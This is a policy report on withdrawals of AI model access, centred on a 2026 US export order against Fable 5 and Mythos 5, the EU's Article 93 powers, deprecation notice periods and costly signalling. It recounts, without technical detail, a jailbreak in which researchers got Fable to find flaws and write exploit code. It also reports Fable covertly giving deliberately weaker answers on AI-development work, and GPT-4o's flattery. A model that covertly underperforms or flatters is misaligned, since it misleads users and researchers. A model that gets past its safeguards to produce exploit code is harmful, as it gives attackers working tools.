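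| Signs of a stolen or shared login | Software suspends the account. | The duty officer, with the employer | The user has a new security key, and a reviewer has checked the account's records. |
| A bypass with a capability gain of 2 or 3 | The duty officer blocks the affected tasks for everyone. | Priya Raman, within four hours | An outside tester spends two working days on the repair and can't repeat the bypass. |
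| Harm to any outside system, or signs that someone has copied the weights | Any duty officer shuts Tern 4 down on every platform. Tern 3 takes over code review if it doesn't share the fault. | Priya Raman, or Jonas Lindqvist if she is away | Northmoor has explained the cause in writing and an outsider has tested the repair. Three organisations return first, and the rest a week later. |
| Nobody decides by the deadline | Software suspends Tern 4 for the organisations affected. | Priya Raman | She has made the overdue decision and recorded why it was late. |

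## When a government orders access withdrawn

A developer that rolls back access voluntarily can choose the smallest measure that works and decide when to reverse it. When a government orders the withdrawal, officials make those decisions, and they may know little about how the developer's systems work. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to identify which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

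### Earlier objections to wider access

US officials had worried since the spring about who could use Mythos. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120, because of concerns about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

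The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials thought one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, might be connected to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked it to, according to someone close to the company. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

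According to the Post, the additions damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 was released. A jailbreak of Fable prompted the June order, but this older dispute may explain why the order also covered Mythos.

### The executive order of 2 June

A week before Fable's launch, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

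Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. Under it, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and officials could help choose those partners. A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

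When Fable 5 launched, agencies still had 53 days to design this framework, so Anthropic had no official process to follow. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected.

The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. Ten days later the Commerce Department required one for Fable and Mythos. The department relied on separate laws whose powers the order left intact, so the requirement didn't necessarily contradict the order, but it made the framework much less voluntary in practice. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that companies now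 knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's pathway.

### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon reported the findings to Anthropic.

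On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also stressed that he was worried about every developer's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and one of its cloud providers.

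Accounts of Friday morning differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, demanded that the company remove both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and gave no details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter, which took effect immediately, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline had passed. Anthropic had switched off both models by about 10 p.m. Some accounts say Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey the letter, but on this timeline that limit applied to the earlier demand.

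To exclude foreign nationals, a company has to know more than who logs in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that requests also arrive through internal tools and autonomous agents with a model built into them. If an American hospital builds Fable into its scheduling software, for example, Anthropic sees a request from the hospital but not the nationality of the nurse who made it.

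### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect without public consultation, and Kessler said that, unlike licence applications, they don't need formal approval from other departments.

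According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the requirement covered exports of either model to any destination and to any "foreign person" anywhere. In export law, foreign persons are people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the US, and organisations incorporated elsewhere. The requirement also covered "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the US, so some of Anthropic's employees lost access. Lutnick warned that violations could bring civil and criminal penalties.

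This was formally a licence requirement rather than a ban, so Anthropic could have applied for permission, but in practice it had to stop immediately and wait.

Lawyers disagreed about whether using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and a Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

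Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the rules already exclude something similar. Giving a foreign person in the US a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal theory plausible but contested. An individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would require proof that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. He also noted that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

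The government's case is strongest for the weights, because they are the technology itself. But Fable's customers never receive them, so a control limited to the weights would have affected some of Anthropic's staff and none of its ordinary users.

Commerce also relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction worldwide. Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. His letter didn't mention cybersecurity either, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

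### Two accounts of the bypass

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects several officials' explanations. Trump adviser David Sacks gave his own on X. Anthropic published its side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and added technical details on 30 June.

| Disputed point | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
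|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials used export controls as a last resort, after hours of requests. | The government had not previously told the company of a national security threat. |
| The bypass | Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". | It revealed a small number of minor flaws that people already knew about. |
| Anthropic's response | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the model or withdraw it. | The finding was too narrow to justify withdrawing the model. |
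| Other models | None was as capable as Mythos, so none posed the same threat. | Other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. |
| Use by foreign attackers | Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the bypass. | The White House never raised Chinese access with the company. |

The rows on the bypass and on other models can be reconciled. Mythos 5 could well have been more dangerous than any other model even if this bypass gave nobody access to its most dangerous abilities.

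Anthropic's tests after the order support this. Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic asked to reproduce the exploit demonstration succeeded. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the research.

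These tests show that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not especially dangerous, but they don't establish what else an attacker could have obtained with the same technique. To find out, testers would need to try it on tasks that Mythos can do but weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe a test of that kind.

The government has published much less. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not a phone call. When members of Congress asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. The department had treated the safeguards Fable had before the order as inadequate, but Anthropic says CAISI praised even those.

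The suspicion of Chinese use would be a much better reason for urgency, but Semafor, which first reported it, said it was unclear what evidence the government had. Without that evidence, the public record supports Anthropic's account of how dangerous the bypass was better than the government's.

Officials have a better case about Anthropic's response. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Anthropic could already send blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It might have been able to send a much wider range of cybersecurity requests there that afternoon, while both sides examined the report. This would have annoyed legitimate users, but far fewer than the complete shutdown did. Ninety minutes was very little time to arrange even that,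 especially if officials gave no details.

### The negotiations and the return

On Saturday 13 June, Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had ended without an agreement.

The condition for restoring access seems to have been one obstacle. Herrera and Nolan relayed press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, but many experts say every current model can be jailbroken in some way. By Thursday 18 June the two sides were working on a more achievable deal, which Politico reported would include a joint method for judging which jailbreaks were serious.

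On the same day, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, what would lead it to lift the order and who would decide. The order would have been much easier to follow if the department had answered these questions in it.

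On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He listed them in an annex and also allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline.

Mythos came back before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. It had a short list of vetted users, whereas Fable was open to the general public. The annex also solved the problem that had caused the complete shutdown, because Anthropic could check a list of organisations but not the nationality of everyone who worked for them.

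Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before restoring access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners. It no longer needed a licence to do so, so the government evidently still had informal influence over access after withdrawing the order.

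### Which changes were conditions

Anthropic changed its safeguards and made several promises before Fable returned. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter of 30 June. In that letter, Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke them. Anthropic's announcement describes the other changes, and it is less certain whether the government insisted on those.

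| Change | Was it a condition? |
|---|---|
| A new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Almost certainly. Sacks had publicly demanded a fix, though no public document sets 99% as the standard. |
| More false alarms in routine coding and debugging | No. They were a side effect of the classifier. |
| Looking for security risks and dealing with them | Yes, for keeping the models available. |
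| Working with the government on standards for current and future releases | Yes, for keeping the models available. |
| Telling the government about malicious activity | Yes, for keeping the models available. |
| Early government access to important new models and their safeguards | Probably. It is the most obvious way to carry out the commitment on releases, but the details are Anthropic's. |
| Computing power and staff for joint research | Probably not. These look like offers that made a deal easier. |
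| A shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks | Possibly. Politico described something similar as part of the deal. |

The three commitments are much vaguer than the classifier, which dealt with a specific technique and which outsiders could test. A developer can hardly prove that it has looked hard enough for security risks, and Lutnick also kept the right to act if "circumstances change". Anthropic got its models back, but Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick's letter included no criteria for a new order and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

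### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has a more formal procedure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 of the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. As adopted in 2024, the article lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

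The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Anthropic and the US government reached a similar bargain in June, but only after the shutdown.

The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm in the EU. Article 93 has no equally specific test for withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. Under Article 94, the provider is entitled to know the exact grounds and normally has at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can act without waiting in an urgent case. The provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

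Under the normal European procedure, Fable would have stayed online for ten working days from 12 June, until 26 June, the day Mythos began to return. That would have been better if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic claimed, but much worse if attackers were already using it. The exception for urgent cases is therefore necessary, but a regulator that uses it routinely will leave providers with little more protection than Anthropic had.

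### The federal phase-out

The US government had already tried to withdraw Anthropic's products from its own staff. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the US. They failed to agree, and in late February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which no US company had been labelled before. The label barred contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the military.

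A government can usually stop buying a product without showing that it is dangerous. The label was more contentious because it also restricted what other companies could use. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March (Adamson, 2026, *Anthropic and Law Firms That Fought Back Against Trump Administration Got Rewarded*).

The early rulings differed. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the Pentagon's label. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic unlawfully for criticising it in public. On 8 April, in the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related Pentagon designation made under a different law. Anthropic could therefore continue to work with other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts. In a report of 31 July, the Congressional Research Service still described the government's disputes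 with Anthropic as ongoing, according to MeriTalk.

The phase-out was easier to carry out than the June order because an agency knows which software it has bought, and six months is long enough to replace most of it. But Anthropic had no fault to fix. It could accept the Pentagon's terms to get the contract back, or try to win in court.

The lawsuits also show why ordinary courts can't be the only way to appeal an emergency order. Judge Lin ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court. At that pace, a ruling on the Fable order, which lasted 18 days, would have come when the order was nearly over.

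### What makes an order workable

The three routes differ most in how much time they allow and how they can end.

| | June export order | Article 93 | Federal phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Foreign persons everywhere | A provider's model on the EU market | Federal agencies, and contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| Notice | None in the letter | Usually ten working days to respond | Six months for the Pentagon and some other agencies |
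| Standard | None published | Serious and substantiated concern, but only for orders to reduce a risk | A risk to the supply chain, which Anthropic disputed |
| Exit | None published at the start | Binding commitments can close the case | None based on repairing a fault |
| Appeal | A lawsuit | The EU's courts | Lawsuits, with mixed early results |

The order's scope should be something the developer can check with records it already has, such as a model, a type of request or a list of organisations. The developer can't check nationality this way unless it has verified each user in advance. The scope should also match the danger. The Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and officials learned nothing new from this about the partners who were using Mythos without those safeguards.

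The right amount of notice is harder to set, because notice gives attackers as well as customers time to prepare. If an attack is under way, the order may need to take effect immediately. If only a few researchers know about a bypass, the government can require the developer to block the affected task within hours and allow several days before any wider shutdown. The block would remove the most urgent danger, and customers would still have time to move their work.

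An order also needs a standard for how serious a problem must be. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, but that standard doesn't help anyone judge how serious a bypass is. If every bypass of a sufficiently capable model justifies withdrawal, no such model can stay on sale, since testers will always find some way past its safeguards. A better standard would measure the bypass, for example by its capability gain on the industry's draft severity scale. Someone other than the developer and the agency seeking the order should score it.

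The condition for lifting the order should be a test that the developer can pass, such as showing that the reported technique for bypassing the safeguards fails at least 99% of the time. By the rule of three, 300 attempts without a success would show this with 95% confidence. If the technique works even once, testers will need more attempts. The order should not require the developer to show that nobody can bypass the safeguards, because no amount of testing can establish that. The order should also lapse after a fixed period unless the government renews it, so that it does not stay in force after officials lose interest.

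An appeal against an order to withdraw access has to be faster than the order itself. An independent review is still possible when the government's evidence is secret, because a reviewer with a security clearance can examine evidence that the developer can't see. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law, so developers and governments disagree less about this power than the events of June might suggest.

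### A model order for Tern 4

Northmoor can't choose the order it receives, but it can make a narrow order practical to carry out. If a government barred certain users from Tern 4, Northmoor could use its records to suspend only their accounts. It could also send the relevant agency the following draft before launch. The numbers are placeholders.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Northmoor blocks all requests to Tern 4 for working exploits, on every platform. Other tasks continue. |
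| Grounds | A tester outside the agency has given the bypass a capability gain of 2 or 3. Northmoor receives the test records with the order. |
| Start | The block begins within two hours of the duty officer confirming receipt. |
| Wider shutdown | The agency may order one after three working days if the block has failed, or immediately if attackers are already using the bypass. |
| Exit | An independent tester tries the reported technique 300 times on the repaired model without success. The agency lifts the order within one working day. |
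| Expiry | The order ends after 14 days unless a named official renews it and gives written reasons. |
| Appeal | A reviewer with a security clearance, who took no part in the order, decides within three days. The block stays on until then. |
| Notice to users | Northmoor may tell users immediately which tasks it has blocked and when the order expires. |

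## Notice, substitutes and transition for users

When a model is withdrawn, software that depends on it stops working, and telling users why doesn't get it running again. A company that builds on a model writes instructions to suit it, tests its answers and learns what mistakes to expect, and must repeat much of this work with a replacement. In a limited deployment, the company may also have to apply for access again, because approval for one restricted model doesn't always cover the next.

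Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists a drawback for researchers, who can't continue studying a model after it is retired. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones. It keeps their weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but gives no date.

A developer can promise in advance how long a model will be available, how much notice users will get before it is withdrawn, who may keep using it until then, and which model will replace it, though no developer can promise permanent access.

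### Minimum lifetimes

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the model's Bedrock launch date as 7 April 2026 and its end of life as no sooner than 7 April 2027. This is a long commitment for a research preview, especially one that Anthropic followed with Mythos 5 after nine weeks. AWS also promises at least six months' notice before retiring a model and has listed no end date yet, so the preview should remain available somewhat beyond April 2027.

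A minimum date applies only to the platform that sets it. Anthropic will retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms on 30 November 2026, but according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Bedrock customers can use it until 8 April 2027. Few people could have switched to Bedrock for the extra four months, because AWS closed the model to new customers on 8 October, eight days after Anthropic announced the retirement. Bedrock customers who keep using the model may have to pay a higher price, set by Anthropic, from 8 January.

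Published minimums aren't always reliable either. AWS promises six months between the start of a model's final phase and its end, and it gave Claude 3 Haiku that long in most places. But in three of its Asian regions, the phase lasted 34 days, from 10 October to 13 November.

A minimum lifetime limits only planned retirement. It would not have kept Mythos 5 online in June, and it does not help a customer that loses its approval.

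### Notice before retirement

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a "publicly released" model. This wording seems to leave out the restricted Mythos models, whose users may have the most to rebuild. On 9 June, the day it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic appears to have marked Mythos Preview for retirement without setting a date.

Anthropic used to give much more notice than this minimum. In the first half of 2025, it announced the retirements of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months ahead. All five of its announcements from December 2025 to September 2026 gave 60 to 62 days' notice. That is probably enough time to switch the model behind a simple chatbot, but it may be too short for a hospital supplier that has to repeat its safety tests.

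OpenAI publishes longer notice periods for its ordinary models, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets new terms for recent ones:

| Platform and type of model | Minimum promise | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platforms | 60 days' notice | Covers publicly released models |
| OpenAI: generally available models | 6 months' notice | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
| OpenAI: specialised variants and image models | 3 months' notice | The same |
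| OpenAI: previews | May be as short as 2 weeks | The same |
| Bedrock: models launched before 7 September 2026 | 12 months of availability and 6 months' notice | Possible price rise in the last months |
| Bedrock: later models | 6 months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model | GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms, including the safety exception |

OpenAI doesn't always give as much notice as its terms set out. On 14 October it gave developers three months' notice that it would shut down two versions of GPT-4o, although under its terms a generally available model should get six. It gave no reason on its deprecations page.

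### Continued access for existing users

A developer can close an old model to new users while letting current users finish their work. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is now open only to customers who already had approval. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the launch of its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on 7 August. On 5 November OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027. This gave customers 88 days' notice, although OpenAI could have given them about two weeks because the model is officially a preview.

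This approach stops more people from coming to depend on a model that is about to be withdrawn. But current users still need a replacement, and OpenAI recommends only "the most capable cyber model available to you". Companies with Daybreak Red can move to GPT-5.6-Cyber, while others would be left with general models, which refuse much of the same work. OpenAI also warns that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval, so customers should apply for the replacement well before the old model ends.

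Existing users can also lose access by accident. Once a Bedrock model enters its final phase, a customer may be cut off after 15 days without using it. A company that scans its code once a month could therefore be locked out before its next scan.

### Automatic fallback

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to check a login page, and a classifier mistakes this for an attack. If the programmer's company has turned on the automatic fallback described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's servers do the following:

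1. They identify the type of risk that the classifier flagged, such as cybersecurity or biology.
2. They send the same request to the model that Anthropic recommends for that type, or to one of up to three models that the company has chosen.
3. They return one response, which names the model that answered and marks where it took over.
4. For about an hour, they usually send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, to avoid repeated blocks.

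At first, Anthropic supported automatic fallback only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. It has since added other models, but some types of request still have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. A request can also fail because the fallback model is busy or the company making the request has reached its usage limit for that model.

The name of the answering model matters because Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users couldn't see. If it detected work on developing advanced language models, it gave a deliberately weaker answer. AI Central's *Grounded* traced the restriction to page 13 of a 319-page system card. Developers soon found it and objected. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported accusations of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and promised to make every fallback visible, but kept the restriction.

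The critics were right about the secrecy, whether or not the restriction itself was justified. A researcher who compares two models will reach false conclusions if one of them has been secretly limited, and a programmer using the limited model may spend days looking for a fault in their own code.

### The June suspension

Customers who used Opus 4.1 had 61 days to prepare for its retirement, but those who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 got no notice in June. AI Central reported that by the night of the government's order, their requests returned an error directing them to Opus 4.8.

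Automatic fallback didn't apply, because only a classifier's refusal triggers it. Someone had to switch models by hand unless the company had written code to do so after an error.

Anthropic kept all its other models running, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Glasswing partners who had not yet upgraded could presumably keep using Mythos Preview, since the order covered only the two newer models. This is a good reason not to shut down an old restricted model on the day its successor arrives.

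A substitute also has to handle the extra traffic. IsDown, which logs service problems, recorded elevated errors on Opus 4.8 just over an hour after the suspension notice. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reported another 42 minutes of elevated errors on 17 June. Neither source gives a cause, and Opus 4.8 also had errors before Fable's launch, so the timing may be a coincidence.

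Press reports stressed how much businesses depend on such models. In NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, Chandrakant Agrawal, head of the software company AppSquadz, said companies could lose whole processes they had redesigned around AI. He recommended using more than one provider, as many firms already do for cloud computing. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, Ashish Tandon of the security firm Indusface said the shutdown broke the assumption that the best technology "stays available to anyone who licenses it".

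These warnings are reasonable, but they are weak evidence of actual damage. Fable had been available for three days, and few companies could have moved critical work to it by then. The same order a year after launch would have done far more harm.

Some customers may have received a partial refund. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reported one for people who upgraded after 9 June and cancelled before 20 June.

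### Fable's changed allowances

Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days, on different terms. Anthropic had promised to include it in paid plans until 22 June. Most subscribers could now spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it until 7 July, after which they would have to pay extra. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that standard seats on Enterprise plans had no allowance. Fable would still not have worked on those seats unless the company had set up extra payments.

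Anthropic then changed the deadline twice. Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reported that the company moved it to 12 July only hours before the existing deadline. The Free Press Journal (2026) found that Anthropic announced the next extension, to 19 July, after the 12 July deadline had passed. Users welcomed the extra time but complained that they couldn't plan around it.

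Subscribers had Fable for about 22 days instead of the 14 Anthropic first promised, though with a tighter limit for most of that time. Anthropic could have annoyed them less by announcing 19 July at the start. But it had said it would include Fable in subscriptions permanently when it had enough computing capacity, so it may not have known how long it could sustain the offer.

After 19 July, subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the half-limit allowance permanently, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. Those on Pro plans and standard Team seats had to pay for what they used, and got a single $100 credit. At Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, the credit would buy at most two million.

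### The removal of GPT-4o

Users may object to losing a model even if the developer offers them a more capable one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that some users had become attached to the model's agreeable style, a milder form of the flattery that had led OpenAI to withdraw an update in April 2025.

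OpenAI (2026) later explained that these subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to other models. It tried to give newer models more of what these users missed. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If this is a share of all users, it understates the model's popularity, because people on free plans couldn't choose it. It could also be a lot of people. If there were 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

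People disagree about how much weight this attachment deserves. VentureBeat reported that a critic named Terre saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as itself a sign of danger, because the model had learned to please people so well that they resisted its removal. That may be true of some users, but others had built habits around a tool that suited them, and a developer can't tell the two groups apart by counting complaints.

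The length of notice also depended on the customer's contract. Individual subscribers had 15 days between the announcement and the removal of GPT-4o. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o probably had little to do with contracts, since individual subscribers had the least formal protection and still got the model's first removal reversed. A developer should therefore ask users what they value in a model before replacing it. Test scores wouldn't have shown that people would miss GPT-4o's warmth, and they may not show that a security team relies on how an old model explains flaws.

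### Long guarantees and urgent rollbacks

The longer a developer guarantees access, the more safely customers can build on a model, but the more it costs the developer to withdraw it in an emergency. In the earlier example with invented units, a full shutdown was worthwhile if there was more than a 20% chance that the alarm was real. Suppose customers could also claim a penalty of 1,000 if the developer broke its guarantee. The extra cost of a shutdown would rise from 999 to 1,999, and it would be worthwhile only when:

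*p* × 5,000 > 1,999, so *p* > 40%

With an alarm that had a 30% chance of being real, the developer would now have a financial reason to leave the model running.

OpenAI allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Every developer of a restricted model needs such an exception, but a broad one makes the guarantee nearly worthless, because a company could call an unprofitable model unsafe and withdraw it overnight. The contract should require the developer to explain the fault in writing and to restore the model if it can repair it. It should also add the lost days to the minimum lifetime, so that a 19-day suspension would move an earliest end date of 7 April to 26 April. Refunds should cover only service that customers paid for but didn't receive, which keeps the cost of a cautious shutdown low.

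A long guarantee can also keep an old model's weaknesses in use. To limit this, a developer can guarantee access to the model but reserve the right to tighten its safeguards. Customers may then get more refusals, as Fable's users did in July.

### A checklist for organisations that depend on restricted models

1. Find out which minimum date, notice period and safety exception apply on the platform you use. Check whether they cover restricted models and previews.
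2. List every program that uses the model, and name someone who will read the retirement notices. Anthropic and OpenAI send them by email.
3. Choose a substitute you already have permission to use. Run typical tasks on both models every few months and compare the answers, speed and cost.
4. Make your software switch models after an error as well as after a refusal, and check that your usage limits on the substitute can carry the full load.
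5. Record which model gave each answer.
6. Keep a second provider for work that can't stop. The same government could restrict both, so for the most urgent tasks consider an open-weight model on your own machines.
7. Know who your users are. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on nationality.
8. Write down how staff would do the work with no model at all, and practise it once before you need it.

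## What these decisions signal to rivals, users and regulators

Rivals, regulators and customers preparing for the next withdrawal all have to guess how the developer will behave. They can't see inside the company, so they judge it by whether it limits a model, when it says the limited phase is over and how quickly it withdraws access after a fault. The company's explanations for these decisions are weaker evidence, because it would probably give the same ones even if they were false.

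### Costly signals

A company's act is evidence for a claim about that company only if the same act would be a greater burden to a company for which the claim is false. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a country that mobilises its troops in a crisis. Mobilising is expensive, so a country that cares little about the outcome is less likely to do it.

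CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It used four kinds of cost, which Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, had set out two years earlier:

- **Tying hands** means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Anthropic did this when it promised a report on Glasswing within 90 days.
- **Sunk costs** fall at the start, as when a company builds a large facility for testing models.
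- **Installment costs** fall later, over time. A developer that holds back a finished model gives up some revenue every month.
- **Reducible costs** also fall at the start, but the sender can earn them back. A company that invests in making its models easier to interpret may later sell more of them.

One of CSET's case studies examined Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude until another company released a similarly capable chatbot. CSET argued that the lost revenue made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. The paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Helen Toner, a co-author who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, later said the paper had enraged the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024).

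Limiting access to a model can cost a developer less if it believes the model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that limiting access costs a developer $80 million in lost sales, and that a reputation for responsibility is worth $60 million. A developer that only wants publicity will release the model, because limiting access would lose it $20 million overall. A second developer believes the model could cause an accident, at an expected cost to itself of $50 million. Limiting access avoids that cost, so the second developer gives up only $30 million on balance, which is less than the reputation is worth.

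Now suppose neither company has enough computing power to serve the public anyway. The sales lost by limiting access fall to $20 million, so both companies limit it. Outsiders see the same announcement as before but can learn almost nothing from it about either company's concern.

### How much one act should change a belief

Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a developer is really concerned, as opposed to seeking publicity. Concerned developers limit access to a model like this 90% of the time, and publicity-seekers do so 30% of the time. After the developer limits access, the probability that it is concerned is:

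(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

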